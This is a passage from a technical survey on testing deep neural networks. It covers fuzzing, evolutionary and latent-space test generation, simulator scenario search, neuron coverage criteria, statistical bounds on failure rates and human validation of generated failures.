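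1. Put the seeds in a queue and give each an "energy", a number that determines how often the fuzzer picks it.
2. Pick an input at random, with a probability proportional to its energy.
3. Mutate it, for example by adding noise, and bring it back within the permitted range.
4. Run the model on the mutant.
5. If the output is wrong, save the mutant as a failure.
6. If the mutant caused a failure or activated new neurons, add it to the queue.
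7. Repeat until the time runs out.

Step 6 allows changes to build up, because a mutant that does not yet cause an error but makes the network respond in a new way becomes a starting point for more mutations. DeepHunter measures novelty with several coverage criteria. TensorFuzz counts a response as new if the network's internal values are far from those for any earlier input.

Accumulated changes can also alter the meaning of an image. Twenty mutations of up to 0.01 each can add up to 0.2. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer prevents this by storing the original image and clipping every mutant to within *ε* of it. DeepHunter relies on cautious mutation settings. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that DeepHunter's developers simply assume the image keeps its meaning.

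Older fuzzers mutate one input at a time, although a graphics card can run a network on a hundred images in little more time than it needs for one. Zhang and Sui rewrote every step of the loop to work on a whole batch. They tested six networks for traffic signs and other small photographs:

| Images | Failures, one at a time | Failures, in batches | Images per second, one at a time | Images per second, in batches |
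|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19,229 | 75,208 | 79.6 | 417.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14,562 | 61,527 | 15.2 | 524.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 16,890 | 25,274 | 10.9 | 430.7 |

The batch fuzzer had 60 seconds for all of a network's starting images, while the sequential fuzzer had 60 seconds for each image. Zhang and Sui wrote the sequential fuzzer themselves because DeepHunter has no official open-source release. The comparison therefore shows what batching adds to the basic loop, but does not rank the new tool against DeepHunter.

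The fuzzer found fewer distinct weaknesses than the number of failures suggests. The 75,208 traffic-sign failures came from at most 45 starting images, an average of more than 1,600 per image. The energy rule encourages this repetition by giving a mutant 100 points for causing a failure and only 10 for activating new neurons, so the fuzzer keeps returning to inputs that have already produced failures. Larger batches gave fewer failures per starting image because each image went through fewer rounds of mutation in the 60 seconds.

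A fuzzer that mutates inputs at random and doesn't use coverage needs only the model's outputs. Coverage guidance requires access to the network's internal values. Zhang and Sui's tool also needs gradients, because about half of its mutation rounds use PGD or its single-step version. The other rounds add noise or push the input towards the edge of the permitted range.

### Evolutionary search and failure maps

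A pixel-level failure can be hard to explain to a developer. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, search instead through the settings of ordinary image changes, so that each failure comes with a recipe, such as "rotate by 8 degrees and reduce the contrast by a fifth". Their method has five steps:

1. Create ten candidates at random. Each is a list of settings for contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness, noise, shift, scale, shear and rotation.
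2. Apply each candidate to the seed images. One copy of an image gets all the changes to pixel values, and four more copies each get a shift, scaling, shear or rotation as well.
3. Discard copies that have lost too much of the original's structure.
4. Score each candidate by how many neurons its images activate for the first time.
5. Move the candidates towards the settings that scored well, with some random variation, and repeat for ten generations. Save every failure along the way.

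This comes to about 500 images per seed. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven algorithms for step 5, all of which move a group of candidates through the space of settings. Starting from 50 MNIST digits, the least successful algorithm found 378 errors and the most successful found 1,702, more than four times as many. The range was similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 317 to 1,533. The algorithm with the highest neuron coverage on the 50 digits found the second-fewest errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh do not report how many errors randomly chosen settings would have caused, so it is unclear how much the evolution contributed.

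Ben Braiek and Khomh did compare their tool with TensorFuzz on a different task. Developers often store a network's weights with less precision so that it fits on a phone, which can change its predictions. They looked for digits on which a network with 32-bit weights and its 16-bit copy disagreed. With the same number of test cases per seed, TensorFuzz found 8 such inputs from 50 seeds, and each of the seven evolutionary searches found between 24 and 71. From 100 seeds, TensorFuzz found 17 and the others found between 66 and 136.

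Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so it can handle transformations and models whose gradients cannot be computed. DeepEvolution, however, uses the network's internal values to score candidate inputs. A tester who has access only to the outputs could instead score candidates by the model's confidence in the correct label.

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion also use evolution, but their aim is not only to find as many failures as possible. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) classes them as model-based generators, which alter an explicit description of the input. For a handwritten digit, this can be the curve of the pen stroke. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs where the model gets one right and the other wrong. These pairs mark the model's decision boundary, where its output changes. The boundary is in the wrong place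 if a person finds both digits in a pair easy to read, but if both are barely legible, the model may be about as good as it needs to be.

DeepHyperion maps how close a model comes to failing across a few features that people understand. The tester chooses the features and divides their ranges into cells. For traffic signs, the features might be brightness and tilt, with ten levels each, giving 100 cells. The search tries to fill every cell and keeps the input that brings the model closest to failure in each one. A developer can then see, for instance, that the model fails in the dark cells at every tilt. A third feature with ten levels would raise the number of cells to 1,000, so a map can cover only a few features at once.

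Merabishvili and colleagues note that these generators are limited by their description of the domain. If the description of a traffic sign has no setting for dirt, the search will never produce a dirty sign.

### Searching inside an image generator

With a generative model, testers don't have to write such a description by hand. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, learns from photographs to turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic image. Small changes to the code slightly change the image's content, such as by thickening a stroke or altering a sleeve, so a test generator can search the codes instead of the pixels. RBT4DNN, a related tool, starts from written requirements.

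A randomly chosen code sometimes gives a malformed image. GAN users reduce this problem by truncation, which pulls a code *w* towards the average code *w̄*:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At *ψ* = 1 the code is unchanged, and at *ψ* = 0.5 it is half as far from the average. Lowering *ψ* makes the images more realistic but also more alike. Merabishvili and colleagues studied how this affects testing, using two kinds of search.

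The first, style mixing, blends the code of an image with the code of a class that the classifier ranks as a likely alternative. A binary search finds the smallest share of the other class that changes the classifier's label. Ten rounds of halving locate that share to within about one part in a thousand. The program then keeps only images that still closely resemble the starting image.

The other, called first-flip search, uses no second class. It lowers *ψ* step by step and stops when the classifier's label changes. In one example, the image at *ψ* = 1 was not a recognisable member of its class. At *ψ* = 0.55, people accepted it as a member, but the classifier now gave it the wrong label.

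In each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images on which the label had changed, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its class. Dividing the number of random codes they used by the number of valid failures gives the cost of one valid failure:

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 45.8 | 18.7 | 21.2 |
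| Style mixing, *ψ* = 0.6 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Style mixing, *ψ* = 0.5 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| Style mixing, *ψ* chosen for each code | 10.7 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| First flip | 26.3 | 3.7 | 16.6 |

Some truncation usually helped, but a different method was most efficient on each dataset, so a tester would have to try several. With only 25 images per setting, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The classifiers were also small, and other image generators, such as diffusion models, may respond differently to their own realism controls.

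These methods need little access to the model under test. First-flip search uses only the labels, and style mixing also uses the class probabilities. However, they need a good image generator for the domain, which can take substantial resources to train. Mazouni and colleagues report that DeepRoad, a tool that adds rain or snow to driving images, required collections of similar driving scenes in different weather. People also have to check the generated images. Without truncation, the two assessors rejected 14 of the 25 MNIST images.

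A generator also reproduces the gaps in its training data. If that data contains few images of signs in low sun, the generator will rarely produce one, and truncation makes unusual images rarer still. The method can therefore miss the same rare conditions that a held-out test set misses.

### Scenario search in a simulator

All these generators test single predictions. A driving model makes many predictions a second, and each affects what the camera sees next. The model may correct one bad steering angle before it does harm, but a series of small errors can take the car off the road. Testers therefore use a simulator to search for whole scenarios in which the model fails, and the oracle is usually a safety rule, such as "no collision". The model under test is called a policy, a function that chooses an action for each observation.

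Mazouni and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on testing and verifying neural policies. Several use a genetic algorithm, which treats each scenario as an individual in a population:

1. Create a set of scenarios, for instance with different weather, traffic and starting positions.
2. Run the policy in each one and save those in which it breaks a safety rule.
3. Score the scenarios by how close they came to a failure.
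4. Keep the most promising ones.
5. Combine parts of them, change some details at random, and repeat from step 2.

Step 2 takes most of the time. If a simulated drive takes 30 seconds, 10,000 scenarios take about 83 hours. Haq and colleagues, whose work the review covers, reduce this time with surrogate models, which are fast models that predict a scenario's score. They simulate only the scenarios with promising predicted scores, then use the results to improve the surrogates. If the surrogates rule out nine scenarios in ten, the simulations take about eight hours instead of 83. However, the surrogates may also rule out some scenarios that would have caused a crash.

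Other researchers train a second policy to make the driving system fail. DeepCollision uses reinforcement learning to change the surroundings while the car is driving. It rewards changes that make a collision more likely, and estimates that likelihood by comparing the car's distance from obstacles with a safe distance. MORLOT extends the idea to several safety requirements at once. Both need handwritten rules to keep the simulation plausible, such as limits on how fast the weather can change. In DeepCollision, the simulation could also become chaotic if the changes came too close together.

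MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for policies, avoids some of this difficulty by changing only the starting situation. It favours starting situations from which the policy earns little reward, and treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. Another method, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, splices recorded episodes together at points where the situations are similar. It needs the policy's training data. The spliced episode may also be impossible, and the method checks for this only at the end, by running the policy.

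Even a realistic crash may not be the policy's fault, since no driver can avoid a car that pulls out two metres ahead. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore count a failure as a bug only if another policy would have done better. Eniser and colleagues use a metamorphic relation to find avoidable failures without constructing a better policy. They make a situation easier, for instance by removing an obstacle, and report a bug if the policy succeeds in the original but fails in the easier version.

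### Choosing a generator

The choice depends mainly on what the tester has access to and what kind of failure matters:

| What the tester has | Kind of failure | Generator to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and labelled seeds | Tiny changes chosen by an attacker | PGD |
| Gradients of several models, but no labels | Visible conditions on which the models disagree | DeepXplore |
| Outputs only, from a fast model | Any error near the existing data | Fuzzing with random mutations |
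| Outputs only, and a list of known conditions | Combinations of conditions that cause errors | Evolutionary search or a feature map |
| Outputs and a good image generator | Errors on images unlike the existing seeds | Search of latent codes |
| A simulator | Errors that lead to an accident | Scenario search, with surrogates if runs are slow |

The domain can rule out some of these. Pixel values in a photograph can be changed continuously, but an app either requests a permission or does not, and a random edit may stop the app from working. For such inputs, the tester should first specify which changes are allowed, as Pei and colleagues did for malware, and then choose a search that can be limited to those changes.

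The number of tests a team can run varies even more than its access to the model. At the speeds Zhang and Sui report, a batch fuzzer can test about 1.5 million small images in an hour, while a simulator that needs 30 seconds per drive can test 120 scenarios. A team testing a driving model could therefore use single images to find conditions the model handles poorly, then simulate scenarios that contain them. A team with little time to check images by hand should prefer small or well-understood changes to existing images rather than images from a generator.

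A random search that uses the same kinds of change and the same number of model runs is a useful baseline for any generator. If it finds as many distinct weaknesses as the guided search, the guided search is not worth the extra effort.

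## Judging whether enough has been tested

A test generator can always produce another input, so a tester needs a way to decide when to stop. Developers of ordinary software often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. An untested statement could contain any mistake, and some standards for safety-critical software require tests to run every statement. Code coverage helps little with neural networks, because every input runs nearly the same code. The numbers the network computes do change with the input, so researchers have tried to measure how much of their range the tests have covered.

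### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold *t*:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here *N* is the set of neurons, *T* is the set of tests, and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, rescaled so that the outputs in each layer run from 0 to 1. If a network has eight neurons and the first test activates five, coverage is 5/8. If the second test activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 7/8, however many of the first five it activates again.

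*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces Pei and colleagues' formula for neuron coverage. As reproduced there, the formula has the symbol for "for all" tests where the text means "some" test. Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding a test could never raise the coverage.

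Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, across eight networks, unaltered test images averaged 85.6% coverage at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. When the threshold is low, ordinary inputs can reach full coverage. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 ordinary test inputs activated every neuron of BERT, an early transformer language model, at a threshold of 0.25. A tester who relied on coverage would stop there, although attacks on the same model still produced errors.

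### Finer measures

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either activated or not. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed a finer measure, *k*-multisection neuron coverage. It divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* equal sections, and reports the share of all sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

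Here $S_i^n$ is the *i*-th section for neuron *n*, and the outputs are not rescaled. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 5 in training and *k* is 10, each section is 0.5 wide. Three tests with outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.1 reach two of the ten sections, because 0.2 and 0.4 fall in the same one. A companion measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs beyond either end of the training range.

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input looks to the network compared with the training data. It uses the network's internal values at a chosen layer, and one version of it is a ratio of two distances:

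$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, x_a)}{\mathrm{dist}(x_a, x_b)}$$

The training example *x_a* is the nearest one to *x* in the model's predicted class, and *x_b* is the nearest one to *x_a* in any other class. The score is the distance from *x* to *x_a* divided by the distance from *x_a* to *x_b*. If these distances are 2 and 8, the score is 0.25 and the input is unsurprising. A score above 1 means that *x* is further from *x_a* than *x_a* is from *x_b*. Surprise coverage divides the range of possible scores into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that the tests reach, so a good test set needs both unsurprising and surprising inputs.

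The mutation score works differently. The tester puts small faults into copies of the model, which are then called mutants, and calculates the share of mutants that the tests can tell apart from the original, or "kill":

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{|\text{killed mutants}|}{|\text{all mutants}|}$$

If the tests kill 40 of 50 mutants, the mutation score is 80%. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making mutants. Some tools alter the trained network directly. Others put a fault into the training process, for example in the training data or settings, so every mutant has to be trained from scratch.

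### What a stopping rule needs

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a coverage criterion. Adding a test must never lower the coverage, the order of the tests must not matter, and the criterion must have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much is left to cover. Neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage meet all three.

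Kim and colleagues argue that Neural Coverage (NLC) meets none of them, although this 2023 criterion had outperformed other criteria in its developers' experiments. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still there.

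NLC's developers had proposed ignoring any input that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, NLC keeps all four and ends at 62.5. If they come last, it discards them and ends at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order of the tests changed the coverage by up to 10.42%. Jinhan Kim had earlier helped to develop surprise adequacy, a competing measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on language models, adding misclassified inputs to a test set also lowered the original version of NLC in all 13 comparisons.

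A criterion can meet all three requirements and still be useless, for example if the neurons that the tests have not activated are unrelated to the model's failures.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

In an early study, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test images and found that coverage rose. They suggested that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. But adding new inputs of any kind can raise coverage, whether or not the model misclassifies them.

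Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised coverage and checked whether the tests got better. They modified two attacks, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. They added a term to both attacks that rewards spreading activation evenly over the neurons in a layer. Increasing the weight of this term usually raised coverage.

They ran the attacks on eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for small colour photographs and two for steering a car. Varying the weight, the layer and the attack's settings gave 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For every suite, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and compared it with three qualities:

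- defect detection, the share of images on which the model erred;
- naturalness, according to two standard measures of how realistic a set of images looks;
- output balance, meaning how evenly the model's predictions were spread over the possible outputs.

They reported 64 correlations for each quality and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7:

| Quality | Strong and positive | Negative, of any strength |
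|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For defect detection, 23 correlations were positive or zero, including two strong positive ones, and 8 were not available. Both strong positive correlations came from one digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same network and attack had a correlation of −0.67.

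Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing coverage is likely to harm defect detection, but their figures support only the weaker conclusion that coverage is an unreliable guide. Only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong, and most of the 56 available correlations were weak, whether positive or negative. The study's design may also have produced some of the negative correlations, because the coverage term added to the attack can change the image in ways that make the attack less effective. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The result is still relevant, because any generator that also optimizes for coverage faces a similar trade-off. Pei and colleagues' search, for example, found fewer disagreements when they turned on its neuron coverage term.

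Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes and makes the outputs less balanced. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

Ren and colleagues addressed the weakness in the early evidence with a control group. They started with 5,000 inputs that a language model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered copies that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. Both sets had the same kind of changes, such as a misspelled word. Across 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, the copies that the model got wrong raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than those it got right. Neuron boundary coverage in encoder models such as BERT, for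 example, rose by 19.8 points with the errors and 19.3 points without them. Of the 26 differences that they could test statistically, 16 were significant. Coverage does respond to errors, but too weakly for a tester to use it to judge whether a set of inputs contains them. Using neuron-level coverage to guide the search also helped little, producing less than 5% more adversarial inputs.

Other criteria have done somewhat better. Guo and colleagues summarise 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. In one that compared test suites of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Another found that mutation scores were more sensitive to errors than either neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. A 2025 study in the survey found that some criteria correlate with the rate of violations of metamorphic relations,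 but the correlations change with the dataset, test set size and relation. Guo and colleagues report that researchers still don't agree on how to evaluate criteria, which makes it hard to say whether such results conflict or measure different things.

Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage by the number of failures found, because coverage measures breadth. A test suite made up only of extreme cases may expose many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested. The objection is fair, and some evidence shows that coverage does track breadth. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, coverage behaved as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when they varied the diversity of the inputs, and in 30 of 33 when they varied the number of categories. But a tester can count the categories in a test set without looking inside the network, so coverage is worth measuring only if it reveals gaps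 that simpler counts miss.

### What coverage costs

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured this in *FuzzInsight*. They tested every combination of seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, including the German traffic signs, for a total of 84 fuzzing setups. The fuzzer started from every test image that the network classified correctly. It altered the images, for example by adding fog, rain or blur or by changing the brightness, and stopped after 15,000 rounds.

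The fastest criterion was latent space class dispersion, the average distance between the network's internal values for an input and the centre of that input's class. The times below are averages over the four datasets on a single desktop graphics card:

| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Average run time |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, from estimated likelihood | 148 minutes |
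| Surprise coverage, from distance scaled by the spread of each class | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | about 18.6 hours |
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage, *k* = 1,500 | about 52.5 hours |

The slow criteria check every neuron in the network, and *k*-multisection coverage checks 1,500 sections for each one. The three fast criteria use only the final layer, so the gap in running time widens as the network grows. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, *k*-multisection coverage took six and a half days, while class dispersion took 126 minutes.

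The extra time had little benefit, as Vekariya and colleagues found that final coverage was broadly similar whichever criterion guided the fuzzer. On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer even reached higher *k*-multisection coverage when guided by class dispersion (79.8%) than when guided by *k*-multisection coverage itself (75.8%). There were exceptions, such as likelihood-based surprise coverage on handwritten digits, which ranged from 20.1% to 41.0% depending on the guiding criterion.

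All 84 setups used some form of coverage guidance, so the study can show which criterion takes the least computation but not whether any of them beats random mutation. The seven criteria gave similar results, as one would expect if those results came mostly from the mutations and little from the guidance. Running the same fuzzer without guidance would have shown whether the guidance helped.

Class dispersion, the criterion that takes the least computation, is also a poor stopping rule, because no value of it means that testing is complete. It is an average, so adding an ordinary image can lower it, and it has no maximum. On the traffic signs, it was 55.7 for the original test set and about 193 for the fuzzer's failures. It can still help a fuzzer decide which of two images is stranger.

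The traffic-sign results also illustrate Kim and colleagues' point about breadth. The original test photographs covered 49.1% of the buckets for likelihood-based surprise, while the sets of failing images covered between 22.7% and 34.3%. A tester who kept only the failing images would therefore have a less varied test set by this measure.

### How many seeds the search has used

Vekariya and colleagues also measured the share of starting images that led to at least one failure. It averaged 7.0% with TensorFuzz's seed selection, which favours recent mutants. It was 64.6% with DeepHunter's, which makes a seed less likely to be picked the more often the fuzzer has mutated it. Their own method, Equalized Sampling, reached 77.6%. It limits how often the fuzzer can mutate the descendants of any one starting image, by default to 100 times. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the share by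 only about one percentage point.

This figure is easier to interpret than neuron coverage. If 93% of the starting images (seeds) produced no failures, the tester should find out why before trusting the result. The fuzzer may never have tried those images, or the model may have handled every change to them correctly. The figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, but also recording the number of attempts per image would. How seeds were chosen also mattered more than the coverage criterion when Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on the failures.

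### Why few teams use these measures

Kao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to software. Each measure needs different preparation. For *k*-multisection coverage, the tester has to record the range of every neuron over the training data. Surprise adequacy requires the network's internal values for that data and, in one version, an estimate of their density. Input distribution coverage, which measures combinations of features in the inputs, needs a separately trained network to extract those features. Mutation testing requires a collection of faulty models. Some measures have no public code, while the code for others depends on broken packages or is complicated to install. Kao and colleagues cite recent interviews in which industrial practitioners complained of the same obstacles and of tools that do not fit into their existing work.

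The tool ADEPT runs several families of measures with one command. The user supplies a model, a test set and, where necessary, the training data. ADEPT does the preparation, saves intermediate results for reuse, and reports the score and the time taken. It currently works only with models built in Keras, a common programming library for neural networks. ADEPT could make it much easier to compare the measures on the same model, but it doesn't determine what score is high enough. If code coverage is 80%, a developer can at least look at the fifth of the statements that have never run, whereas the purpose of the neurons missed at 80% neuron coverage is usually unknown.

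### Bounding the failure rate with random draws

Statistics offers a stopping rule that has a clear meaning without any access to the network's internal values. The tester draws *n* inputs at random from the operating distribution, which consists of the inputs that the model will meet in use, with their real frequencies. As with the random variants discussed earlier, a model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent draws without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

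$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand draws without a failure again give a bound of about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the bound now applies to real use instead of to one kind of variant. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, at most about one such test in twenty would produce no failures. A bound of 1% takes about 300 draws without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

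The calculation also works when the model fails on some draws, but the same bound then takes more draws to establish. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 draws to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and with five failures, about 10,500. The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance, because someone who keeps drawing until the result looks good will sometimes get a low bound by luck.

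Many models make too many errors to get a clean result. The traffic-sign network in Vekariya and colleagues' study was 99.69% accurate, so it would misread about nine signs in 3,000. A team can still use the method for a rarer and more serious kind of failure, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The team also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. At 0.1%, a car that passes 100 signs a day would misread one every ten days on average.

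The draws must be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but they all show one road in one kind of weather, so testing on them gives almost no evidence of how the model performs in fog or at night. Drawing single images from many drives, places and seasons would be better. The model must also stay the same. If developers retrain it on the failures from the sample, they need a new sample to test the retrained model.

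Each draw also needs a correct label. At ten seconds per image, labelling 3,000 images takes a little over eight hours, which is feasible for many projects. A metamorphic relation can't replace the labels, because it would bound only how often the model's predictions disagree with each other, not how often they are wrong.

### Why the bound fails for searched inputs and attackers

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of exposing a failure as an input in real use. A search violates this assumption because it is designed to find inputs that cause failures. Vekariya and colleagues' four networks scored between 74% and 99.7% on their ordinary test sets, but averaged 2.8% on the inputs that the fuzzer had saved as failures. The fuzzer kept those inputs because they caused errors, so the average does not imply that the networks fail 97% of the time in real use.

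It is hard to estimate a failure rate from a search that finds no failures. A fuzzer may try a million variants of the same 50 photographs, but those variants are far from independent samples. They may also include changes that rarely occur in use and leave out common ones.

A tester can concentrate on difficult conditions and still estimate the overall failure rate if they sample randomly within each condition and know how often each condition occurs. Suppose 1% of a car's driving happens at dusk, and the model fails on 20% of 1,000 random dusk images and 0.1% of random images from other times. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. Two-thirds of the expected failures happen at dusk, but an ordinary random sample of 1,000 images would include only about ten dusk images, too few to estimate the failure rate there well. A tester can't weight a fuzzer's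 results in this way because nobody knows how often its variants would occur on the road.

How often a model fails hardly matters against an attacker. If it fails on one input in a million, a random test of 3,000 inputs will find no failures 99.7% of the time. But an attacker with access to the gradients can construct a failing input, even one that would never appear in the operating distribution.

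## Checking that the failures found are real

A search for failures can produce inputs that reveal nothing about the model, such as a photograph darkened until nobody could read the sign, or a handwritten 5 bent until it becomes a 6. Before acting on a reported failure, a tester needs to check that the input is valid, that it still has the label the oracle assumed, and that it does not repeat a failure already on the list. The altered 5 may be a valid digit, but it fails the second check because its correct label is now 6, so a model that reads it as a 6 is right.

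Many evaluations of test generators leave these checks out. Guo and colleagues report that researchers most often judge coverage-guided generators by the number of failures they find. Some also inspect the new inputs by hand or measure how far they are from the originals.

### How many reported failures people confirm

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that people who know the domain can recognise and confidently label. It need not be realistic, since a digitally altered image of a dog can look very odd and still clearly show a dog. An ordinary program can check its inputs, as when a square root function rejects a negative number, but a neural network accepts any image of the right size. An animal classifier given a picture of a car therefore returns the name of an animal.

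They compared five test generators. DeepXplore, which they adapted to test a single model, and DLFuzz both alter pixels, but DLFuzz makes much fainter changes. Sinvad changes the latent code of an image generator, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of such a generator's first layers. DeepJanus alters the outline of a digit.

Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images of a handwritten 5, 100 of a 5 on a house number, and 20 of a pizza. DeepJanus produced only the digit images, because Riccio and Tonella found no suitable way to describe a pizza photograph by its outlines. They recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two assessors looked at each image and either named what it showed or marked it as outside the domain. One question in each survey had an obvious answer, to screen out careless participants.

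In the table, "invalid" is the share of images that both assessors placed outside the domain, leaving out images on which they disagreed about validity. "Changed" is the share of valid images that no longer had their original label:

| Generator | Handwritten: invalid | Changed | House numbers: invalid | Changed | Pizza: invalid | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 19% | 8% | 23% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
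| DLFuzz | 0% | 1% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Sinvad | 0% | 42% | 10% | 91% | 40% | 17% |
| Feature Perturbations | 1% | 46% | 19% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 7% | 39% | 91% | – | – |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. Of Sinvad's 100 house-number images, the assessors disagreed on 26, called 7 invalid and read about 61 as a different digit, leaving about six confirmed failures. The causes differed by tool. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some images almost white or black, while DeepJanus reduced colour photographs of house numbers to black-and-white outlines. The percentages may not hold for other classes because each task started from a single class, and the pizza results rest on only 20 images per tool.

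Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with 364 assessors and newer image generators. They ran the same evolutionary search inside a variational autoencoder (described below), a GAN and a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise step by step. Adding up the results of the three generators at the larger of two search steps gives these totals:

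| Images | Reported failures | Valid, according to both assessors | Valid and with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 282 | 175 | 90 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 244 | 78 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 195 | 88 | 46 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 186 | 167 | 78 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 197 | 179 | 122 |

People confirmed 363 of the 1,104 reported failures, or about a third. Counting only reported failures can reverse the ranking of the tools. On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most reported failures (95) but the fewest confirmed ones (4), while the GAN had 83 reported and 15 confirmed. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was far ahead, with 37 confirmed failures to the GAN's 5.

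Other recent results look better. In a human check of *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that combines a language model with a diffusion model, only 1 of 300 generated images no longer matched its label. For driving scenes, assessors confirmed that the road was still present in 98.9% of cases, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure comes from 13 usable answers, so two missing pedestrians account for the whole shortfall. A missing pedestrian matters more than a missing tree because the test could then wrongly count driving through an empty crossing as a failure.

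The 300 images were a random sample of everything the tool generated, whereas the earlier studies looked only at failures. The difference is important because images whose correct label has changed are concentrated among the reported failures. Suppose the correct label changes for one image in 300, and the model classifies those images correctly by their new content but errs on 1% of the rest. Then 30,000 images would produce about 300 real failures and 100 false ones, so a quarter of the reported failures would be false. As with the faulty pairs discussed earlier, this matters most for good models. In a previous experiment, Riccio and Tonella found that failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the model under test was a good one.

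People may also accept a doubtful image more readily when they are told its intended class than when they have to name it themselves. Merabishvili and colleagues told their two assessors the intended class of each image. The assessors accepted at least 22 of 25 clothing images in every setting, but only 13 to 17 of 25 CIFAR-10 images.

### How automatic validators work

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so several tools use a model of the training data to estimate validity. A common choice is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder *E* compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder *D* tries to rebuild the image from that list. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold *τ*:

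$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2 > \tau$$

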